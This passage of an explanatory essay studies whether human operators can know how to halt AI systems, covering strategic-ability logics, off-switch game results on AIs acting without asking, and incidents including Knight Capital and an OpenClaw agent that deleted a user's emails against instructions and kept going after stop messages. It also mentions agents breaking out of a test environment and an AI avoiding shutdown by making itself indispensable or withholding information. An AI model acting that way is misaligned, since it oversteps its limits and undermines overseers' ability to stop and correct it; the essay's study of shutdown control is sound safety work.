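These times exclude generating the models, which took about 44 minutes for the largest. On the voting model, exact checking was fast when no strategy existed, taking only 0.12 seconds with four voters. The long times came from finding a strategy when one existed.

The 100% rates are less encouraging for shutdown than they seem. A conclusive answer means either that one plan wins against every possible arrangement of the hidden cards, or that the declarer loses to some arrangement even with all the cards face up. So none of the ordinary bridge deals was like the dark panel, where each possible state has a winning move but no single move works in all of them. Jamroga and colleagues found by hand that the gap between the bounds grows with decks of more than 20 cards. They also found their method useless on two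 older benchmarks, whose players forget their own recent moves.

*Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim, 2025) presents a newer version that avoids building the complete model. It computes the lower bound on a small model that contains only the agent's own view. With five voters, the old computation took 2,659 seconds and the new one took less than a hundredth of a second, after about 9 seconds to build the small model. When voters could vote again, the small model for 50 voters took under a minute to build. So far the method handles only single agents, goals the agent can observe, and formulas without nesting. It could therefore check whether one operator knows how to halt a system now, but not whether the operator will continue to know how throughout the system's operation.

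### What current tools check

Kurpiewski and colleagues ran their comparison on STV, a model checker that searches for uniform memoryless strategies. They chose it because most other model checkers, including MCMAS and PRISM-games, focus on strategies for agents with full observation. MCMAS does have an option for uniform strategies, which the 2017 experiments used. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes a version of STV that can shrink a model before checking it. This version offers both the fixpoint approximation and a direct search for strategies, and it displays the winning strategy, which operators could use as a first draft of a stop procedure.

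Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) use ATL\*AS, a tool that assumes full observation and perfect recall, to check a richer relative of ATL. They report handling a model with over three million states in less than an hour and a half. They also model two defenders who protect five servers from an attacker they can only partly observe. Because the exact problem is undecidable, they approximate it with handwritten rules that turn a defender's observations into a level of suspicion, which determines the available actions. The defenders needed a budget of at least 10 to guarantee success under one rule and at least 14 under two others. However, a strategy can still use facts the defenders can't see to choose among the permitted actions, so a positive result doesn't show that the defenders know what to do.

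A tool that assumes full observation will approve the dark panel, so anyone who relies on a tool's result about a stop control needs to know which kind of strategy it searched for.

### Where the model comes from

Galimullin and colleagues list e-voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts among the systems that people have verified with these logics. A modeller can copy the rules of a voting protocol because designers wrote them. But a neural network gets its behaviour from training, and nobody has a list of its modes or the transitions between them.

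A network running on a digital computer has finitely many states, but far too many to list. Just 22 components that can each be on or off have more than four million combinations, which exceeds the largest bridge model. A modeller has to merge states, and this is safe only if the simplified model includes everything the AI can do that matters for shutdown. If the model omits a mode change that the real system can make, a procedure that doesn't work may pass the check.

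One cautious response is to give the AI in the model every action it might conceivably have. A halting strategy that works against this stronger AI also works against the real one, provided the model is right about what H can see and do. This approach suits controls that work the same way whatever the system's internal state, such as a single button that halts it in either mode. If the right control depends on the internal state, a modeller who allows for every conceivable action will probably find no halting strategy.

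The input must also specify which states H can't tell apart, as in Jamroga and Kurpiewski's definition of a model, and no algorithm described here can discover this. It depends on the network, the monitoring equipment and what the operators can infer from its readings. If the modeller treats two states as distinguishable when H can't tell them apart, the checker may return a false "yes". Modelling a dark display as a working one is the same mistake.

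Real monitors also make errors, and knowledge in these logics is all or nothing. If a wrong press is final and H has no other source of information, the correct formal verdict is therefore the same for a monitor that is right about the mode 99% of the time as for a completely dark display.

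## The off-switch game when human and AI see different things

The logics in the earlier sections treat the AI system as an opponent that may make any move the model allows, whether or not it would want to prevent a halt. But designers can also try to give a system goals that make it accept being switched off when that is right, and researchers mostly use game theory to study whether this works. The best-known result is reassuring, but it depends on the human knowing what the AI's action is worth. If the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, an AI with exactly the human's goals may do best by sometimes acting without asking. Giving the human better information can even make the AI ask less often.

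### A robot that accepts its off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering a single action. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can wait, which means telling the human what it plans to do and leaving the decision to them.
- It can switch itself off.

If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is.

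A rational human who knows U lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Suppose the robot thinks that U is equally likely to be +3 or −1. Acting at once is then worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 3/2, because the human will block the action in the bad case. In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

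Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the values the robot considers possible. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The human's answer tells the robot whether U is positive.

A robot that is certain about U has no use for this information, and if it thinks the human might make a mistake, it should not wait. In the paper's example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. If the human errs only sometimes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the human's errors. Designers could make a robot wait more by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful.

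All this depends on a human who chooses according to U, the real value of the action. In the switch panel example, this means the display is working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human and the robot may have different information about the world, but they mention only the case where the robot lacks a fact the human has. They also warn that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human, and that with another source it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that an AI's deference depends on where it can get its information as well as on how well calibrated its beliefs are.

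### Two partial views

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human sees everything that matters. Their game has four steps:

1. Chance picks a state, and the human and the AI each receive an observation that may depend on it.
2. The AI acts, waits or switches itself off.
3. If the AI waits, the human approves the action or refuses it.
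4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went through.

A *policy* assigns an action to each observation a player can make, so it is uniform in the sense used earlier. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained a piece of code for the job. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The code is of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

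| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, approving yields an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it yields (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human approves. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

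In the best pair of policies, the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0.

| State | Payoff if the code runs | AI always waits | Best pair of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, legacy code | +3 | Human refuses | AI runs it |
| Version 1.0, modern code | −5 | Human refuses | Human refuses |
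| Version 2.0, legacy code | −1 | Human approves | AI runs it |
| Version 2.0, modern code | +5 | Human approves | Human approves |
| Expected payoff | | 1 | 7/4 |

The whole difference comes from the first row. If the AI always asks, a human on version 1.0 must refuse good legacy code to avoid the crash that modern code would cause. If the AI runs legacy code without asking, it gains 3 in one case out of four. It loses nothing on version 2.0, where the human would have approved the legacy code anyway.

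Garber and colleagues suggest treating the AI's waiting as a signal. When the AI waits, a human who knows its policy can infer that the code is modern. In this game, the signal makes the human more certain but doesn't change what they do, because their answers are the same in both columns. The AI would do just as well if the human inferred nothing from the signal.

Garber and colleagues argue that there is still reason to worry about an AI that acts alone only when this serves the human, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything the human wants. In the File Deletion Game, for instance, the payoff includes no value for being asked. The AI acts alone half the time, which raises the average payoff by 3/4 compared with always waiting. A human who valued being asked at more than 3/2 each time would therefore be better off if the AI always waited.

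### When one side's view adds nothing

An observation is *redundant* if it says nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observation already does. Garber and colleagues prove two results about this:

- If the AI's observation is redundant, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always wait.
- If the human's observation is redundant, some optimal pair has the AI never wait.

The better-informed player can decide alone, even without knowing the full state, because the other player has nothing to add. The original off-switch game is an example of the first result, because the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't.

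In the File Deletion Game, neither player's observation is redundant. If the human could also see the type of code, the AI could always wait, and the human would approve exactly the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If instead the AI could also see the version, it could earn the same payoff without asking the human.

### Better information and less deference

Garber and colleagues show that an AI can ask less often when the human sees more or when the AI sees less, even though the two previous results might suggest that it would ask more often.

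For the first, they use a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B. The human sees the version and the AI sees the type:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version. On version 1, approving is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −3/4 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2, they approve. The AI's best reply is to always wait, which is worth 6/6 = 1 on average.

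If the human can see both digits, they still refuse on version 1.0 but approve on version 1.1. The payoff would rise to 7/6 if the AI still waited every time. But the AI can raise it to 8/6 = 4/3 by running code A without asking and waiting only when it has code B.

The AI no longer has a reason to ask before running code A. When the human refused on both versions, running code A without asking would have gained 1 on version 1.0 and lost 2 on version 1.1. The better-informed human approves on 1.1 because code B is so useful there, so the loss of 2 happens whether or not the AI asks. Acting alone now changes the outcome only on version 1.0, where it gains 1.

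In the second example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert, and the AI can count the bugs:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An AI that can distinguish all three levels should wait when there are few or some bugs and act alone when there are many. When it waits, novices approve and experts refuse, for a payoff of 11/6. If the AI cannot tell "some" from "many", it has to treat them alike. With an expert, acting alone loses 1 when there are some bugs but gains 2 when there are many, so the AI now waits only when there are few, and the payoff falls to 10/6.

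Letting the human and the AI communicate has similar effects. If the AI can report its whole observation, it can always wait without loss, and if the human can report theirs, the AI never needs to wait. When communication is more limited, extra messages can make the AI wait more or less often. In one example, the AI has three possible observations. With no messages it always waits, and with three it can label each observation and again always wait. With two messages, Garber and colleagues have it label the two observations for which a wrong approval is harmful and act alone on the third, which may be by far the most common. With the payoffs they print, always waiting does equally well when there are two messages (both policies earn 39/4), but acting alone on the third observation does better if one payoff is raised from 1/(1 − 2p) to 1.5/(1 − 2p), where 1 − 2p is that observation's probability.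 In another example, the AI waits in two cases in five when the human can send a one-bit message, but in only one in five when the human can send nothing.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their examples show that giving the operator a better display or making the AI less observant doesn't always make the AI more deferential.

### Why the logic gives a different answer

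In the logic of strategic ability, H never loses a halting strategy by getting a better view. To prove this, we fix a model's states, actions and transitions, and compare two versions of what H can see. We write ∼ for the coarser view and ≈ for the finer one, so that q ≈ q′ implies q ∼ q′. Suppose a uniform strategy s gives H subjective ability in state q under the coarser view.

1. The strategy s is still uniform under the finer view. If q₁ ≈ q₂, then q₁ ∼ q₂, and so s(q₁) = s(q₂).
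2. It still leads to the same paths, because the transitions have not changed.
3. H considers no additional states possible, so s halts the system from all the states that H now considers possible.

H therefore has subjective ability under the finer view too. The first two steps are enough to show objective ability, and the same argument, applied to histories, works for an operator with perfect recall.

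The counterpart of this proof in the game concerns the payoff. Players with better views can still follow their old policies, so the best payoff available to them cannot fall. Garber and colleagues prove this for every game of the kind they study, with a suitable definition of "better". But neither player is trying to maximise how often the AI waits, so when the human's view improves, the best pair of policies may change and the AI may wait less. In the logic, by contrast, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ already requires a strategy that works against everything the AI can do, so the AI has no new behaviour to adopt in response.

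The proof shows only that a good strategy still exists, and a human may fail to use it. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the AI's decision to ask reveals. Suppose the payoff depends on one of three equally likely rows, which the human sees, and one of two equally likely columns, which the AI sees. The payoffs are +1 and +1 in the first row, +2 and −3 in the second, and −4 and −4 in the third. The human approves only in the first row, because the second is worth −1/2 on average, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If the human can see only whether the row is the third, they approve in the first two, which together are worth 1/4 on average. The AI then waits in the first column and switches itself off in the second, and the expected payoff rises to 1/2. An AI that cares only about the shared payoff would therefore prefer this human to see less. The human who sees every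 row could also have earned 1/2 by approving in the first two, so the extra information did not reduce the payoff they could achieve.

### The game as a halting property

We can translate the File Deletion Game into a concurrent game structure by counting the system as halted if the code never runs. At the start, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is false, because the AI can run the code before the human has a move. Once the AI waits, the formula is true. "Always refuse" is a uniform strategy that works for every version and any code. The human therefore has subjective ability, and would have it even if they could see nothing.

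The human in this game knows how to halt the AI but may not know whether they should. Let "right" mean that the code has run and was worth running, or that the human or the AI has stopped it and it was not worth running. Suppose the AI always waits and the human is on version 1.0. The human should approve legacy code and refuse modern code, but can't tell which they are facing. As on the dark panel, Kₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F right is true, but 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F right is false because no single answer is correct in both cases.

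If we build the AI's best policy into the model by deleting its other moves, the AI waits only with modern code. A human who is asked then knows that the code is modern, as the missing display would have shown, and both formulas are true. But the human and AI still cannot be right in all four states without talking, because the human has to decide for both types of code, and the two types require opposite decisions. In the terms used earlier for groups of overseers, they have distributed knowledge of how to choose correctly but not common knowledge, so they earn 7/4 instead of the 2 they could earn with full information.

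The translation shows a weakness in each approach. The halting property is false at the start whether the AI would always wait or never would, so it doesn't distinguish a system with good incentives from one determined to keep running. It also treats a loss of 1 the same as a loss of 5. The game assumes that the human has a single off switch that always works. If the human instead faces two switches and a dark display, a deferential AI is of limited help unless it reveals which mode it is in. The game's results also hold only for an AI that shares the human's payoff, whereas a strategy that satisfies ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted works against any AI that fits the model.

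### Costly questions and repeated play

Garber and colleagues assume shared payoffs, a single round, a rational human and questions that don't reduce the payoff. They expect these assumptions to fail in practice. The last one matters even in the original game. In the example where U was +3 or −1, the expected payoff from waiting was 1/2 higher than from acting, so the robot would stop asking if each question reduced the payoff by more than that.

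*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes such costs and lets play continue over many rounds. In each round, the AI chooses to "play" or "ask" while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the AI or shut it down only if the AI asks and the human oversees in the same round. To isolate what would make an AI defer by choice, Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention. As a result, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is false whenever the system is running, however well it behaves.

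Under their main theorem, if an AI gains by switching from asking to playing in one state, the human does not lose. The theorem requires that the two players' incentives fit a common scale and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked, so it doesn't cover someone who values being asked for its own sake. If each side also has private rewards of up to κ per round, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99 this is 400κ, so even a small conflict of interest can greatly weaken the guarantee.

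Overman and Bayati test the idea in a grid world where the AI's usual route crosses lava. The human can recognise danger but doesn't know the way to the goal, and corrects the AI by picking a safe move at random. Over 2,500 rounds of training, safety violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the players went from intervening about half the time to 28.2% of the time. A second test used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, but a language model also played the human. The formal model assumes both players see the full state, so it doesn't address the problem of the File Deletion Game.

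### Humans who make mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the human's rationality as a matter of chance. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that it is unrealistic for the irrational human in that model to always pick the worse option. In their model, the human is rational within cognitive limits and informs the AI by stating preferences. They prove that an AI facing such a human stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. They also point out that people choosing between options they cannot compare may choose differently each time. The AI could mistake this for irrationality and have less reason to defer.

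Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, add a second AI to the game. In one version, a defender facing an attacker can ask a human for advice, and the human picks the better of two moves with probability p. If p = 1, the defender prefers to ask whenever it is uncertain which move is better, but if p = 1/2, it never strictly prefers to ask.

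In another version, two AIs are unsure whether their interests conflict. With some beliefs, an AI becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational. This resembles the finding about better-informed humans but has a different cause, because the human in these games knows which game is in progress.

### Making the AI wait regardless

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the partial views but gives up the idea that the AI should simply maximise the shared payoff. The AI has five goals in order of priority:

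1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The first goal gives the AI +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and its weight exceeds anything the AI could gain on the other goals by not waiting. This reward does not depend on what either side can see, so better information for the human cannot make the AI wait less. Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

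In the File Deletion Game, an AI that must always wait and cannot send messages earns 1 and so gives up 3/4. But Nayebi's AI can send messages. If it truthfully says which type of code it has, the human knows everything and the payoff is 2, which is more than the AI could achieve by acting alone without a message. The payoff lost to mandatory waiting therefore depends on how much the AI can tell the human.

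Nayebi proves that an AI can defer perfectly and still do harm on average, because the human may approve bad actions. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that switching the AI off is not itself harmful on average and that the human refuses whenever their own information makes refusal the better choice, a condition he takes from Carey and Everitt.

He also extends the result to many rounds, where the AI's goals are only learned approximations and the theorem limits the probability of a violation. But the theorem's conditions are very restrictive. A safety margin that is smaller than the fourth goal's weight, α₄, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the AI's discount factor. Because the weights sum to more than 4α₄, γ must be below 1/9. The multi-round guarantee therefore covers only an AI that values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before, and such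 an AI would hardly plan ahead.

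## Two incidents in which the first attempt to stop a system failed

In the off-switch game, the human has one switch that always works, but people who need to stop a real program may have several controls, some of which do nothing or make things worse. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a stream of faulty share orders, and one of their attempts produced more of them. In 2026, a user of the AI agent OpenClaw repeatedly told it to stop deleting her emails, but it continued until she shut it down at the computer it ran on.

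In both cases, the people may have had no working control, or they may just not have known which control would work. A clearer display or manual would help only if they lacked that knowledge.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's system was conventional software, not AI. The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

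The fault was in an automated router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight began installing new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

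On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled each customer's order. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected them from several sources. The firm's main risk monitor lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate. It also didn't show each account's limits or raise automatic alerts.

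Staff had a better clue in 97 emails that an internal system sent them before the market opened. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

While looking for the source of the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. With the new code gone, further customer orders set off the old Power Peg code on those servers too.

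#### Which fix would have worked

The SEC did not report what the staff believed when they removed the new code. One guess is that they suspected a defect in it, in which case going back to the old version was a natural thing to try. A simple model then has two possible faults, which look the same to the staff, H:

| What H does | If the new code is defective | If one server lacks the new code |
|---|---|---|
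| Remove the new code from seven servers | Faulty orders stop, normal trading continues | Faulty orders spread |
| Take the eighth server out of service | Faulty orders continue | Faulty orders stop, normal trading continues |
| Disconnect the router from the market | All orders stop | All orders stop |

The real fault was the one in the right-hand column. Let "fixed" mean that the faulty orders have stopped and normal trading continues. Then Kₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X fixed is true, because each fault has a remedy, but 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X fixed is false, because the two faults need different remedies. The staff had a strategy that would achieve this goal and could know that one existed, but they chose the wrong one. Their mistake was costly, but they could still correct it, unlike a wrong press on the original switch panel.

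The model gives a different result if the goal is only to halt the router. Disconnecting it works for either fault, so 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted is true, meaning that the staff knew how to halt it. Yet the faulty orders continued for 45 minutes. In these logics, people know how to do something if their information supports a plan for doing it, even if they haven't thought of the plan or aren't willing to use it. Disconnecting the router would also have stopped legitimate business.

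The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. This suggests that they could disconnect it, but the SEC's order doesn't say so directly or explain how Knight finally stopped the trading orders. The third row of the table is therefore an assumption.

The modeller must also decide whether H's observations include the unread emails. If they do, then perhaps H could tell the two faults apart and therefore knew how to fix the router. But an unread email is no more useful to H than a dark display, so leaving the emails out is more realistic.

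### Halting within k steps

If the staff could disconnect the router, the halting property held all morning, because "eventually" sets no deadline. To add one, we write F≤k for "now or within the next k steps". The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k halted means that H has a strategy that halts the system within k steps, whatever the system does.

With full observation, the backward computation from the section on model checking already gives the answer, because the states it has collected by round k are exactly those from which H can halt the system within k steps. On the panel where the AI first picks a mode, the computation adds the state "start" in round 2, so H can halt the system from there in two steps but not in one.

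Under partial observation, whether H knows how to halt a system can depend on the deadline. If H has a memory and a wrong press on the dark panel does nothing, H can try the n switches one after another, but the right one may come last. So 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k halted is true if k is at least n and false if it is smaller. With two switches, H knows how to halt the system within two steps but not within one.

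In a finite model, any memoryless strategy that is sure to halt the system also meets some deadline. Suppose the model has N states in which the system is running.

1. If a path stayed in running states for more than N steps, it would have to visit one of them twice.
2. H's strategy would prescribe the same action on the second visit as on the first.
3. Everybody else could then repeat their moves too, and the system would go round the same loop for ever without halting.

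This contradicts the assumption that the strategy is sure to halt the system, so the system must halt within N steps. But N may be in the millions, so the length of the deadline matters more than whether there is one.

At Knight, the average loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. At that pace, staff who wanted to keep the loss below $100 million had roughly ten minutes. (This is a crude estimate, because the pace probably rose when the fault spread to more servers.)

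Some deadlines are too short for any human to meet. Knight had set a $2 million limit on total positions in the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. That is nearly $2.5 million per second on average, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. If H stands for the staff alone and k is one second, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k halted is false however good their displays are. It can become true only if the coalition also includes an automatic control that blocks orders once the account reaches its limit. The SEC criticised Knight for not linking the limit to such a control, although Knight did have automatic shutdown for some strategies of one of its trading groups.

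### The OpenClaw email agent, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (TechBriefly, 2026), ran it on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails without waiting.

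Willison (2026) describes a screenshot Yue posted of her chat with the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the host computer.

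Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly reported more than 200, while Gizmodo wrote that the agent had deleted her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails. Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes the agent's own figure of "hundreds", which included emails it had archived rather than deleted. None of Yue's posts quoted in these reports gives a number.

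#### A change of state that the user could not see

Yue blamed *context compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, when a conversation nears this limit, the program replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer receives all of it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this as replacing the agent's internal state and points out that whatever the summary omits does not reach the model in later steps.

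Compaction can move the agent from a state in which it has the rule "ask first" to one in which it doesn't. Yue could not tell these states apart, because the chat on her phone looked the same in both and still showed her instruction. She had tested the agent for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but by her account only the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, so in those earlier tests she saw only how it behaved before compaction.

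The agent's work may not reveal the change either. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forcing compaction barely changed models' scores on test tasks. But in real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. So an agent may keep working competently towards its goal after losing the instructions that limit how it pursues it.

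Experiments make Yue's explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar inbox and a similar rule, and ran 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary omitted the rule (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 in which the summary included it (8%). When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the rule therefore makes a violation much more likely, but an agent may break the rule even when it is in its context.

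Yue had tried to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which she wondered whether she had missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence against compaction as the cause, because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule.

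#### Why the messages did not stop it

Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't explain why it ignored Yue's messages, which were recent. More likely, she used the wrong words. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code after the incident, shows that the previous version accepted only "/stop" and six single words as stop commands: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Capitalization didn't matter, but the command had to be the entire message, and none of Yue's messages consisted solely of one of these commands.

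A stop command acts on the program that runs the model. Other messages sent during a task go to the model and by default only steer what it does next, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. If OpenClaw already worked this way in February, "STOP OPENCLAW" was a request to the agent. A request can succeed only if the agent cooperates, and ATL's ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ excludes this weaker kind of possibility.

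Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue afterwards that a plain "stop" would have worked. They may well be right, but she hadn't said which version she was running. A stop command ends the agent's current run, but OpenClaw's documentation has a separate instruction for background processes that the agent has started, which is to ask the agent to kill them. If one of those processes was deleting the emails, a stop command might not have been enough.

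### Out of reach, not identified or too late

Suppose H does not know how to halt a system within k steps. There are three possible explanations, and we can separate them by asking two further questions:

| Explanation | Could H halt it within k steps with full information? | Does H know how to halt it if there is no deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| No working control within reach | No | Perhaps |
| Working control not identified | Yes | No |
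| Control identified too late | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, H lacks access, which more information would not fix. In the other two rows, H lacks knowledge, either entirely or until after the deadline. The bottom row also covers people who know a slow way to halt the system but not a fast one.

Suppose k is shorter than the time Yue took to reach the Mac mini. She knew how to halt the agent if there was no deadline, because killing the processes would work whatever the summary contained and whichever words the program accepted. The middle row therefore doesn't fit the incident as a whole, although it may describe her position while she had only the phone. If a plain "stop" would have worked, the bottom row fits, because she could have halted the agent quickly from her phone but knew only the slower method. If it would not have worked, the top row fits, and remembering the manual perfectly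 would not have saved the emails.

The explanation for Knight depends on the goal and the deadline. The staff had less than a second to keep the account below its limit, so no control available to them could have done it. They could in principle have stopped the faulty orders while normal trading continued, but they had to find the fault first and took too long. If the goal was just to halt the router within ten minutes, perhaps none of the rows applies, because the staff may have had enough time and a control that worked for either fault, but not used it.

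#### What one incident can prove

An incident is a single path through the model. It can refute the claim that a particular strategy is sure to work, so Yue's messages prove that "STOP OPENCLAW" was not a reliable way to stop her agent, and Knight's experience proves the same about removing the new code. The halting property requires that *some* strategy succeed on *every* path. A failed attempt doesn't refute it, because another strategy might work, and a successful attempt doesn't establish it, because the same strategy might fail on another path. Killing the processes on the Mac mini stopped an agent that did nothing to prevent it, but might not stop one that had started a copy on another machine.

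Incidents are also weak evidence of how often stopping fails, since hardly anyone writes a post about an agent that stopped when told to. Wang and colleagues' sessions show how often rules were broken, but only for one model, and they didn't test whether users could stop the agent once it had started deleting.

OpenClaw's developers responded by adding more phrases that stop the agent, so a user who panics is more likely to type one that works without having read the manual. The code change added phrases such as "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", but at first "do not do that" still didn't work. Version 2026.2.24-beta.1 added that phrase and stop words in other languages, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still has to be the whole message, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so by default that message goes to the agent as a request. Users can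 change this with a setting that makes any new message abort the current run, but they have to know about it beforehand.

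## Knowing when to pause: OpenAI's rules after the July 2026 incident

The staff at Knight Capital and the owner of the email agent knew something was wrong but struggled to stop it. People can also fail to stop a system because they don't realise they need to, even if they have a working stop control and know how to use it. This seems to be roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test environment weeks after staff had seen the first signs of trouble. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show that the alert is false.

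### Asking for shutdown at the right time

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what it takes for a shutdown instruction to protect the person who gives it. In their model, the AI makes one decision before the human can ask it to shut down and another one afterwards. U is the value to the human of what happens, and U₀ is what that value would be if the system shut down. The AI's behaviour is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

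- *Obedience*: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. If the human asks for shutdown, the system is certain to shut down. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where the human would not in fact have asked.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever E[U | o] < E[U₀ | o], where o is everything the human observes. That is, they ask whenever continuing is worse on average than shutting down, given what they can see.
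- *Caution*: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average.

An AI that lacks caution could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human would then have no reason to ask it to shut down. Vigilance describes the human's behaviour, but the AI can undermine it, for example by withholding information.

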